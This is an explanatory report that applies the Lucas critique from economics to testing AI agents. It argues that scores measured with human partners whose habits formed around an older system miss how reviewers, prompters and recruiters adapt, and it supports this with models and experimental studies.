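# The Lucas critique and the evaluation of AI agents whose human partners adapt

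## What is the Lucas critique, and how does it apply to testing an AI agent?

The Lucas critique is an objection to the common practice of predicting a new policy's effects from statistical relations fitted to people's past behaviour. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that these relations are a poor guide to how people will behave under different rules, because they chose their past behaviour in response to the old rules. The same difficulty arises when a developer tests a new AI system with people whose habits formed around an earlier one.

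Suppose a software company uses an AI system to write changes to its code, and an engineer reviews each change before it goes live. The system makes frequent mistakes, so she reads every line and runs the code. The company then tests a better system by having her review its work for a week. She still reads every line, and almost no faulty changes get past her, so the company switches to the new system. Over the following months she sees one clean change after another, begins to skim, and eventually approves routine changes after reading only their summaries. The new system makes fewer errors than the old one, but each error is now more likely to reach customers. The test result was accurate for that week, but it depended on reviewing habits that the engineer had learned under the old system and later dropped.

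In this report, the *agent* is the AI system, not a person as in economics, and the *partner* is anyone who works with it, uses it, supervises it or is judged by it. The *partner's policy* is her rule for acting in each situation, such as which changes she reads closely, which she runs and which she approves without checking. *Adaptation* is a change in that rule because the agent has changed, which economists call re-optimising. The new agent's *fixed-partner score* is its performance with partners who still follow their old policy, and its *adapted-partner score* is its performance once they have adapted.

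### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of British unemployment and wage growth from 1861 to 1957. He found that wages tended to rise fast when unemployment was low. Other economists recast this as a relation between unemployment and inflation, and the large forecasting models of the period included it. It seemed that a government could choose permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

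Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment where it was. Economists tested this by running simulations on most of the major models, and the results all contradicted it. Lucas replied in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these tests were irrelevant, and he gave an example to show why. The example uses output, which moves opposite to unemployment.

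Imagine a seller in one of many separate markets. She sees the price of her own good straight away but has to guess at the general price level. A rise in her price may mean that demand for her good has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or that all prices are rising, which is no reason at all. Unable to tell the two apart, she attributes part of the rise to each. So when inflation runs above what sellers expected, all of them mistake some of it for good news about their own market, and total output goes above its trend:

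output − trend = *s* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here *s* stands for how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Suppose, with made-up figures, that inflation has averaged 2% for twenty years and sellers expect 2%. Because expected inflation never changes, it becomes part of the constant term in any equation an economist fits. The fitted line is clean and stable, and it shows higher output in years of 4% inflation. Adding past inflation rates to the equation would not improve the fit or reveal that anything was missing.

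Now a government relies on the line and aims for 4% inflation every year. At first output rises above trend, because sellers still expect 2%. Once they expect 4%, the inflation no longer surprises them, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%. Lucas thought something like this was happening as he wrote. The fitted curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation, but not the adverse shift in the curve that followed.

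The slope of the line is no safer than its position. In Lucas's model

*s* = *β* × *τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

where *τ*² is the variance of prices between markets, *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect, and *β* reflects how readily sellers shift production from one period to another. A policy that makes inflation more erratic raises *σ*². Sellers then learn less from any single price, respond to it less, and *s* falls. The other two quantities have a fair claim to stay put: *β* depends on such things as how well goods keep in storage and when people prefer to work, and Lucas saw no reason to expect *τ*² to vary systematically with the government's management of demand.

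An economic model consists largely of people's decision rules. Those rules are best responses to the situation people think they face, including what they expect to happen later. A new policy changes the situation, so it changes the rules, and with them the model that the economist was using to forecast the policy's effect. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, criticizes standard evaluation for letting the policy rule change while holding fixed the way people form expectations. Lucas proposed treating the behavioural parameters *θ* as a function *θ*(*λ*) of the parameters *λ* that describe the policy, rather than as fixed numbers, and estimating that function.

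The errors can be large. Lucas worked through the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If firms expect the credit to come often and end quickly, they rush to invest while it lasts, and its effect on the amount of capital they want is about seven times what it would be if they thought the credit was permanent. A more realistic pattern, five years without the credit and one year with it, gives a ratio of about 4.5. The same credit has these different effects because firms believe different rules govern when it is offered.

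### What stays the same when the rule changes

The line relating output to inflation is a *reduced form*, a relation fitted to observed behaviour without modelling the choices that produced it. *β* is a *structural parameter*, a quantity such as a preference or a cost from which behaviour follows, and which is meant to stay the same under a new policy. A quantity is *policy-invariant* if it does stay the same when there is a change in the rule people respond to. Giving a parameter an economic interpretation does not make it policy-invariant, so a structural parameter may still change.

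"Reduced form" has several meanings, some of them in conflict, as the econometrician James Heckman notes in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010). For the Cowles Commission, the research group that developed the framework in the 1940s and 1950s, a reduced form was a way of writing a structural model so that everything determined inside the model was expressed in terms of things determined outside it. In the modern sense, which is the relevant one for evaluation scores, it is a fitted relation with no model of choice behind it.

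Lucas claimed little originality for the idea, which is older than his critique. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo imagines speed tests on a car driven along a flat, dry road. The tester could establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and could use it to drive. But the relation would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. He added that autonomy is a matter of degree, since any system of relations may rest on a more basic one that would hold under still more changes.

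Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a structural model, which describes how people respond to their circumstances, is useful when a policy is new, as Heckman (1999) recounts in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. If a government has tried a policy before, and conditions are otherwise comparable, it can look up what happened. A government that has never taxed a certain good has no such record, but it may know how buyers and sellers respond to price. Since a tax is simply a higher price to a buyer, the government can add the tax to the demand and supply equations and solve them again to forecast its effects. This works only if the new tax resembles price changes that people have already experienced. Heckman points out that if the government instead introduced random taxes where people had never known comparable uncertainty, no past variation would correspond to the change,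 and even correct structural equations would not give a forecast. Marschak also saw that many questions need only part of the structural model.

In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz defined a structural relation as one that is invariant to a *class* of interventions, as Heckman (2023) reports in *Econometric Causality*. Such a relation supports forecasts for policies in that class, which Heckman warns is "not necessarily all interventions". So whether a model of the reviewing engineer is structural depends on which changes of agent it is meant to cover. The effort she needs to read a line of code may well be the same whether the agent errs often or seldom, but it will probably change if the new agent writes in a programming language she barely knows.

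### Carrying the argument over to agents

The correspondence runs as follows.

| In Lucas's argument | In testing an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The government's policy rule | The agent |
| The decision rules of households and firms | The partner's policy |
| Expected inflation | The partner's beliefs about how reliable the agent is |
| The fitted relation (reduced form) | The evaluation score |
| Preferences and technology | The partner's goals, and what checking costs her |

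Let *h*(*a*) be the policy that a partner settles into when working with agent *a*, and let *V*(*a*, *h*) be the performance of agent *a* with a partner who follows policy *h*. The function *h*(*a*) corresponds to Lucas's *θ*(*λ*). If *a*₀ is the old agent and *a*₁ the new one, the fixed-partner score is *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀)) and the adapted-partner score is *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₁)). A developer who releases *a*₁ based on the fixed-partner score is assuming that partners will keep following *h*(*a*₀) after the agent changes.

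The analogy between a test score and the Phillips curve is imperfect, because a score is a single number and the curve is a fitted line, but both summarise joint behaviour without showing why people behaved as they did. That omission is harmless when the score is only a record of the test. Using the score to forecast how the agent will perform after release makes the mistake Lucas described, even if past forecasts were accurate. Lucas granted that the big economic models predicted the next few quarters well, partly because their users kept adjusting them as new figures arrived, but he argued that this success was no evidence of how well the models could be used to compare policies. Similarly, a test that has tracked an established agent's performance month after month may still misjudge its replacement.

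People's responses look harder to forecast in the agent case than in the textbook one. Lucas thought that they could be forecast only when people and the forecaster share an understanding of the new rule. If a government changes course piecemeal and without announcement, people find out gradually, and no model will predict how their behaviour changes. He therefore concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". The engineer is more like a citizen who hasn't been told about the change. A published error rate may mean little to her, and she forms her view of the agent from the changes that reach her. Her habits may therefore take a long time to change, and it may be difficult to predict where they will settle.

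No established literature applies the Lucas critique to the testing of AI agents. Researchers are certainly aware of the practical problem, since *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) deals with the challenges of evaluating interactive language-model systems. But those who cite Lucas explicitly mostly work on simulating people. *ADAGE* (2025) observes that fixed behavioural rules expose economic simulations of households and firms to the critique. It has the simulated actors learn rules that depend on features of their environment, while an outer layer of the program changes those features. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests that simulated people built from language models are less open to the critique, "if at all", because a language model can interpret an unfamiliar policy in context and reason through its implications. Neither paper addresses whether an agent's score will hold up after release,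 but both bear on whether a simulated partner could help predict that.

### Reacting and adapting

A live test with real people is still subject to the Lucas critique if it ends before their policies change. People respond to what the agent does during the test, but they can do that under a fixed policy. Suppose the engineer reads closely any change that touches payments, asks for a test when the summary is vague, and approves the rest. If the new agent writes clearer summaries, she will ask for fewer tests under the same policy. A week's trial captures that response, but it ends too early to show her policy changing two months later, when she stops reading payment changes closely because this agent has never got one wrong.

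Lucas's example of household spending follows the same pattern. Households spend in line with a weighted average of present and past income, with fixed weights, which is their best estimate of the income they can count on. Then the government adds a random supplement that averages zero. Current income is now a less reliable sign of lasting income, so a sensible household gives it less weight. The old formula still predicts average spending correctly, but it gets the variability of spending wrong, and that error does not fade with time.

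"Skim after fifty clean changes in a row" could itself be seen as a fixed rule that covers a longer history, in which case the engineer never adapts and merely reacts slowly. This is partly right, and it is Haavelmo's point that a deeper and steadier relation may lie beneath one that shifts. In practice, the distinction between adapting and following a fixed rule depends on the length of the test. In a trial of twenty changes, an engineer who follows the fifty-change rule is indistinguishable from one who will always read carefully. An evaluator who could write down the longer rule, and show that it held across a range of new agents, would have a structural model of her in Hurwicz's sense.

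### Distribution shift and Goodhart's law

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* when the data a system meets in use differs from the data in its tests. The cause is usually outside the system, such as a change in tax law or a new kind of customer. That shift would have happened whichever agent the company had picked, so a fresh sample of cases fixes the test for every candidate. When people adapt to the agent, the agent itself causes the shift. The engineer would come to review each candidate's work differently, so no single sample of real conditions is enough to compare them, and the conditions a new agent would create can't be sampled until it is in use.

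The effects of a policy change and an outside shock can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Heckman notes that outside shocks can make fitted economic relations unstable just as policy changes can, and that the supply shocks of the 1970s definitely did so. If reviewers check less in the months after a release, it may be because the agent is better or because they had more to review.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In the familiar AI example, a developer trains an agent against a benchmark until the score rises without any improvement in the underlying ability. The engineer's case is different because nobody is trying to raise the score. She skims to save time and may never have heard of the score. Keeping the test secret is a reasonable defence against Goodhart's law, but it would not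 stop her from skimming.

The Phillips curve example makes the distinction harder to see because the government did use an observed relation as a policy tool. But Lucas's mechanism requires only that sellers come to expect higher inflation, so a lasting, unintended rise would have shifted the curve too. The two problems can also make each other worse. A developer who tunes an agent to raise its fixed-partner score is fitting it to the reviewing habits of people who worked with its predecessor, and those habits may change if the new agent does well.

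## How does a score measured with fixed partners go wrong?

A new agent affects performance twice, first when it replaces the old one and again when its partners adapt to it. A fixed-partner score registers only the first of these changes. In the notation of the previous section, the total change in performance is

*V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₁)) − *V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₀)) = [*V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀)) − *V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₀))] + [*V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₁)) − *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀))]

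The first bracket changes the agent and leaves the partner's policy unchanged, which gives the *direct effect*. The second bracket keeps the new agent and lets the partner's policy change, which gives the *adaptation effect*. The split is an algebraic identity, since the fixed-partner score *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀)) is added in one bracket and subtracted in the other. A developer who tests with fixed partners estimates the direct effect, and a larger test of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise.

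### A reviewer who checks less

Take the reviewing engineer again, with made-up numbers. The agent gets a share *q* of its outputs wrong, and she catches a share *e* of the errors. Every error that gets past her costs her 2 units of trouble later. Checking costs her *e*²/2, so each step towards catching everything is harder than the last. She picks *e* to minimise

2*q*(1 − *e*) + *e*²/2

which gives *e* = 2*q*, up to the point where she catches every error. The company measures the share of outputs that are still wrong after her review, *q*(1 − *e*).

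| | Agent's error rate | Share she catches | Outputs left wrong | Her own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40% | 80% | 8% | 0.48 |
| New agent, old policy | 20% | 80% | 4% | 0.40 |
| New agent, adapted policy | 20% | 40% | 12% | 0.32 |

The company's test forecasts that 4% of outputs will be wrong, but the actual figure is 12%. The direct effect of halving the agent's error rate is −4 percentage points and the adaptation effect is +8, so the share of wrong outputs rises by 4 points. Checking less was a reasonable choice for the engineer, whose own loss fell from 0.48 to 0.32. It would have fallen only to 0.40 if she had kept checking as hard as before.

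Since *e* = 2*q*, the share of outputs left wrong is *q*(1 − 2*q*), which peaks at 12.5% when the agent errs 25% of the time. As an agent's error rate falls toward 25%, more outputs are left wrong, and only below 25% does further improvement reduce the share. A replacement for the 40% agent must therefore err less than 10% of the time to leave fewer outputs wrong than the old agent did. Adaptation can also reverse the ranking of two candidates. With reviewers used to the old agent, a candidate that errs 35% of the time leaves 7% of outputs wrong and one that errs 25% of the time leaves 5%. After reviewers adapt to each candidate, the figures are 10.5% and 12.5%.

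These numbers depend on an assumption about how burdensome checking is, and other goals and burdens would explain an 80% catch rate equally well. Whatever the reviewer's goals, the share of outputs left wrong is the agent's error rate times the reviewer's miss rate, so the result gets worse whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the example, the error rate halves while the miss rate triples, from 20% to 60%. It would take data on real reviewers to know whether they ease off that much.

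The size of each effect also depends on which change comes first. If the engineer's catch rate had fallen to 40% while the old agent was still running, 24% of outputs would have been wrong, making the adaptation effect +16 points. Swapping the agent afterwards would have lowered the error rate by 12 points. The total change is +4 points in either order. Changing the agent first is the natural order here because it matches what a test before release measures.

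### When adaptation helps and when it hurts

If the company scored the agent by the engineer's own loss rather than by wrong outputs, her adaptation couldn't worsen the score, because she chooses the policy that minimises this loss with the new agent and is free to keep her old one. In the example, adapting lowers her loss from 0.40 to 0.32, so the fixed-partner score is too pessimistic.

For a small change of agent, adaptation would also hardly matter to such a score. At her best level of checking, the benefit of checking slightly more just balances the extra effort, so a small change in how much she checks leaves her loss almost unchanged. Nearly all of the change in her loss therefore comes from the agent itself, a result known as the *envelope theorem*. In the example, the adaptation effect lowers her loss by 2(Δ*q*)², where Δ*q* is the fall in the agent's error rate. That is 0.08 for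 a fall of twenty points but only 0.0008 for a fall of two points, compared with a direct effect of 0.008. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of choices, not just the mathematically convenient sets that older versions required, wherever the best achievable value is differentiable. It therefore applies to a reviewer who can only read, skim or approve, except at the points where she switches between them.

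When the agent's error rate falls from 40% to 38%, the fixed-partner forecast is that wrong outputs will drop from 8% to 7.6%, but they rise to 9.1% once the engineer adapts by checking less. The adaptation effect is nearly four times the direct effect, and a smaller upgrade would not shrink that ratio. The extra errors and the saved effort almost cancel in the engineer's own loss, but the company's score includes the errors but not the effort.

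*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* shows, in a model of competitive markets, that behaviour which costs firms only a second-order amount of profit can produce first-order changes in output and employment, as George Akerlof and Janet Yellen had conjectured. Similarly, the engineer loses only 0.0008 by keeping her old policy after a two-point improvement, so she may be slow to change it, but the change will still matter to the company when it comes.

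If the company counts the engineer's effort at full value, the switch leaves it worse off only when a wrong output does it more than 6 units of harm, three times the harm to her. Harm that large is easy to imagine when customers bear the damage.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this difference in weights in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker either does a task herself or hands it to an AI and decides how hard to check its output. If her institution weighs success, failure and effort as she does, access to the AI cannot lower the value of her work. But in their illustrative figures, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the institution, which counts only 0.3 of each unit of her effort. She succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Those figures imply that a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors will hand over the task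 entirely once doing it herself takes more than 1.4 units of effort. At that threshold, switching leaves her no better or worse off, but the institution loses about 2.2 units per task. Because the switch is all or nothing, a slight improvement in the AI can trigger it.

When workers bear the cost of their own effort, a better assistant can lower output, but it doesn't always. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that with a fully reliable assistant, a worker of given skill cuts her effort by no more than the assistant contributes, so output never falls. Output can fall if the assistant sometimes fails and she has to commit her effort before she knows whether it has. In a simple case of their model, a day's effort costs her 0.3 and is enough to finish a job worth 1, while the assistant either does the whole job or contributes nothing. When the assistant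 succeeds 60% of the time, her work adds 0.4 to expected output, so she does it and the job always gets done. When it succeeds 80% of the time, her work would add only 0.2, so she stops and one job in five goes unfinished. This loss disappears if she can see each failure in time to step in.

A more capable assistant can also lower output while its reliability stays the same, depending on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish. This never happens with logarithmic or power-law returns, but it does, at least at first, if marginal returns shrink at an increasing proportional rate. An evaluator would have trouble telling which case applies to a given job.

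The argument that adaptation can't hurt also assumes that partners judge the agent correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that access to an AI's advice cannot worsen the decisions of someone who combines it optimally with what she already knows. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens when a worker overrates the AI. The worker in their model tries to complete as many projects as possible in a fixed number of hours, and Qi and Wang score the result by the number completed. She sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and she reviews and corrects the output. If she judges the AI accurately, a better AI never reduces the number she completes.

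Suppose that setting up a project takes an hour, and that an hour of review repairs a faulty output 63% of the time. Qi and Wang's equations then imply that a worker completes about 32 projects in 100 hours without the AI. With an AI that gets 18% of projects right alone, she completes 35 if she judges its accuracy correctly. If she thinks it gets half of them right, she stops reviewing and completes 18. Underrating the AI does less harm, because better versions still help her, though less than they could. Qi and Wang doubt that experience fully corrects such beliefs, partly because an AI's performance varies so much from task to task and new versions arrive within months.

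### Better AI and human effort

These models develop an older idea, that a capable AI crowds out human effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or to an AI. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability *E*. The person learns what the options are worth with probability *e*, and bears the cost of the effort herself. If the AI has the final say, her findings matter only when it comes up empty, so she works until

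(1 − *E*) × *b* = the marginal cost of her effort

where *b* is what she gains from her favourite option. A higher *E* therefore means less effort, and the danger is that people "fall asleep at the wheel". When the person has the final say, the left side becomes (1 − *Eβ*) × *b*, where *β* is the fraction of *b* that she would get from the AI's choice. She then works at least as hard as she would under the AI's authority, but still eases off as the AI improves.

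Suppose that the cost of effort is a simple quadratic, *b* = 1, and the person's favourite option is as good for the organisation as the AI's. Her effort under the AI's authority is then 1 − *E*. When *E* is 0.2, the organisation's expected payoff is 0.84 of the maximum. If *E* rises to 0.5, a forecast that holds her effort fixed predicts a payoff of 0.90, but the actual payoff is 0.75. This special case is unfavourable to the AI, because a person without one would learn everything, leaving the AI nothing to add. In general, a better AI always helps if her effort responds weakly enough to it.

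Agreement about the options doesn't protect the organisation, because she alone bears the burden of the effort. Agreement actually increases the organisation's loss when she makes less effort. If her favourite option were worth only half as much to the organisation, that loss would be smaller, and a better AI would never lower the payoff. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best with a less reliable AI than it could build. Where a person has the final say, it may even prefer an AI biased towards options she dislikes, because she will work harder to avoid them. They do not cite Lucas, and they study organisational design rather than testing.

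An organisation could instead raise the reward for careful work, but this gets expensive. If the engineer loses *k* units for each error she misses, she catches a share *kq* of the errors. For her to keep catching 80%, *k* must be 2 when the agent errs 40% of the time, 4 when it errs 20% of the time, and 80 when it errs 1% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves.

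### The critique as a proposition about learned models

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, cites Lucas directly and restates his argument for *world models*. These are programs, usually neural networks, that learn to predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Let *x* be the state of an economy and *π* the government's policy rule, which turns *x* into an action. Leaving out random shocks, suppose that

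next state = *G*(*x*, *π*(*x*); *θ*)

where *θ* stands for structural parameters such as preferences. A program that has learned *G* can forecast the effects of a new rule *π*′ by putting it in place of *π*. One that has learned only the combined path from *x* to the next state has the old rule built in, and its error is the gap between *G*(*x*, *π*′(*x*); *θ*) and *G*(*x*, *π*(*x*); *θ*).

The proposition assumes that the policy rule affects *G* only through the current action. For the engineer, this would mean responding only to the output in front of her and never to the agent's track record, which is the fixed-partner assumption again. Xu acknowledges that the condition fails when people's behaviour depends on what they expect of the rule in future, as it does for a partner who adapts. A forecaster then has to solve the structural model again to find people's new decision rules, and no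 amount of data from the old regime will reveal them.

Xu also trained several kinds of program on simulated economies under one policy rule and tested them under another. Under the original rule, errors were at most about 0.08, in units of the variables' usual variation. When government spending became higher and more persistent in a basic model economy, errors ranged from 0.69 for a linear predictor to 2.9 for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A rule that made it cheaper to start a firm moved the economy much further from the training conditions, and errors reached 13 to 19. When the central bank responded more strongly to inflation, the economy stayed within its usual range and errors were only about 0.2.

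Tests with fixed partners can mislead even when the change to the agent is small. In the reviewer example, the forecast for the two-point upgrade is off by only 1.5 percentage points, but that is enough for it to predict an improvement when the result gets worse.

Training the same programs on an equal amount of simulated data from a range of policy rules cut the errors in the firm-entry economy to between 0.03 and 0.72. The test rules lay within that range, so the programs did not have to extrapolate. Xu did not compare this with training on varied data from a source other than a structural model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from economic structure and how much from variety alone. The structural model was also guaranteed to be correct in these experiments, because it generated the test data too. An evaluator who simulated an engineer's response to an agent she had never worked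 with would have no guarantee that the model was correct.

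## How much do people change their behaviour when the agent changes?

In the previous section's models, the adaptation effect can be large or small and can raise or lower a score, so researchers have to measure it. A trial that gives some people the old agent and others the new one measures the total change in performance. To separate the direct effect from the adaptation effect, researchers also need the fixed-partner score, which is harder to get because people start adjusting as soon as they see what the new agent does.

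The same models suggest that adaptation should help when the score includes everything the partner cares about and she judges the agent correctly, and that it may hurt otherwise.

### Replaying old prompts on a new model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects for a change of image generator. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 online participants to reproduce a picture by describing it to an AI. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten descriptions, or prompts, and earned $4, or $12 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and participants did not know which they had.

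The score measured how similar each prompt's images were to the target, using a neural network that compares pictures by their content. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this gap grew with each attempt.

To get the fixed-partner score, Jahani and colleagues ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which raised the score by 0.0084. Prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 scored another 0.0079 higher on the same model. The direct effect therefore accounts for 51% of the total gain and adaptation for 49%. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* gives 48% for adaptation; it estimates the parts in separate regressions, so they need not add up exactly. The adaptation estimate is the less certain of the two. Its p-value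 of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation could account for anything from a small fraction of the gain to most of it.

The split also depends on which change comes first, as it did for the reviewing engineer. On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than prompts written for DALL-E 2, with a difference of 0.002, well within chance. If users had changed their prompts before receiving the new model, nearly all of the gain would be attributed to the model, because extra detail in a prompt helps only when the model can act on it.

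Replay holds the prompts fixed, which is stricter than holding the user's policy fixed. A user whose rule is to describe whatever the last image got wrong will write different prompts for DALL-E 3 without changing her rule, because its images have different faults. A live trial would capture that reaction but replay can't, so the 49% probably includes some of it as well as changes in users' policies. Replay also requires an agent without memory. DALL-E handled each prompt in isolation here, and participants knew it. In a long exchange with a coding agent, the engineer's tenth message responds to what the agent did after the ninth, and it may make no sense if replayed to a different agent that did something else.

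Users and evaluators wanted the same thing in this experiment, a close match, and adaptation helped. But the score left out the users' effort, so the result could have gone the other way. In Jahani and colleagues' own model, image quality is

1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* her effort, and each unit of effort costs her *k*. Her best choice of effort is ln(*θs*/*k*)/(*θs*). The preprint says that this rises with the model's capacity, but that is true only while *θs* is less than about 2.7 times *k*, and the model assumes that *k* is small. Take *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.1. When *θ* doubles from 0.5 to 1, her best effort falls from 3.2 to 2.3. Quality would go from 0.80 to 0.96 if she worked as hard as before, but it only reaches 0.90. A model of effort alone therefore predicts that users ease off, much like the engineer. The participants wrote more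 instead, and what they wrote worked better. They were probably learning how to write for DALL-E 3, which is a different matter from deciding how hard to try.

The journal version adds a second experiment, in which 1,857 people designed logos with the same models. A typical brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, with a pine tree, hops and barley. Because there was no target image, a language model compared the logos in pairs nearly 21 million times, and Jahani and colleagues used the results to give each logo a strength score. DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.57 standard deviations. About 93% of that increase came from the model and 7% from the prompts, though the prompts' share was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

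In the logo task, people's prompts changed about as much as before, growing 25% longer, but the change hardly affected the result. How much people visibly adapt is therefore a poor guide to how much their adaptation affects the outcome. Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, since someone copying a picture can see what is still wrong with the attempt, but someone designing a logo has no fixed standard to check it against. The way the logos were measured may also explain the contrast, because raters comparing them often disagreed so much that a modest benefit from better prompts could have gone unnoticed.

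To see whether software could adapt prompts on users' behalf, a third group of participants can be compared with the others. This group used DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's standard set-up, in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. The rewriting removed 58% of the new model's advantage in the copying task, apparently because GPT-4 added details that the target picture didn't have. It made no clear difference for logos.

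Each of these participants used one model for under half an hour, and none switched to the other. Someone who has used an agent for a year has more to unlearn when it changes.

### When an update breaks old habits

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who had something to unlearn. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labels objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker can accept Marvin's label or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and having the answer computed earns nothing. At first Marvin is right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepts its labels makes nothing on average. To earn money, she has to learn which objects Marvin tends to get wrong, such as blue squares.

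Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it used to get right. The first update raised the team's earnings, but the second left them lower than they would have been with no update, even though Marvin's accuracy had risen by the same amount.

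The payoffs show how much damage is possible. Suppose a worker knows exactly which fifth of the objects Marvin gets wrong, and that an incompatible update moves all of its errors outside that fifth. Her average earnings per object are then:

| | Old policy | Adapted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.2 cents | – |
| Compatible update | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Incompatible update | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

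In the incompatible case, the direct effect is −3 cents and the adaptation effect is +3.2 cents. This is the reverse of the engineer's case, where the agent's improvement helped and adaptation undid it. A fixed-partner test of this update would greatly underestimate the team's eventual performance, though it would be accurate for the first few days. Compared with having no update, the worker loses 3 cents on each object she handles under her old policy and gains only 0.2 cents on each one she handles after adapting, so she needs fifteen objects after adapting to make up for each one before. If the developer releases another incompatible update before she has recovered her losses, she never comes out ahead.

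In the experiment, performance dropped at the update and then steadied as workers learned the new pattern. This fits the rule for the sign. Workers were paid by the team's score, which already included the cost of not trusting Marvin, so the only obstacle to a gain was the time it took to learn.

Developers can easily produce incompatible updates by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second. The second version always performed better overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct answers. Penalising new errors during training raised that share, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

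The game makes learning unusually easy because workers see the result of every decision immediately. An engineer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it for weeks, and may not connect it with the new agent. But she knows her subject and can draw on that knowledge to judge a change herself. Workers in the game couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves because defects were assigned at random.

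### Recruiters with a more accurate AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a better AI makes skilled people work less. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. They received an hour's pay plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua could check their answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy. Each recruiter was randomly assigned advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, a nearly perfect one, or no advice. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was.

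The figures below are for the 32 applications that counted, which came after a practice phase. They combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

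Recruiters spent over 11 seconds less on each application with the better AI than with the worse one, and followed its advice about 21 percentage points more often. Those with the better (85%) AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the time difference came from the weaker AI slowing people down rather than, as the title suggests, from good AI putting them to sleep. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they presumably spent the extra time weighing what they had already seen. That extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to 7.8 in the second. Because the response shrank by about a third within an hour, it is weak evidence of how people will behave after a year.

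The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker than the evidence on time. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the confidence-weighted measure is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). The claim that recruiters gained little or nothing from a ten-point improvement in the AI is better supported, because the p-value of 0.52 implies a confidence interval that excludes gains in correct decisions of more than about two points.

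Inattention may not be the reason. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% alone, against 74% for the recruiters who used it. In this task, recruiters who accepted everything would have done better than those who used their own judgement, so the company would have gained if people had relied on the AI more. In code review, by contrast, the agent's output is the starting point and a careful reviewer can only improve it.

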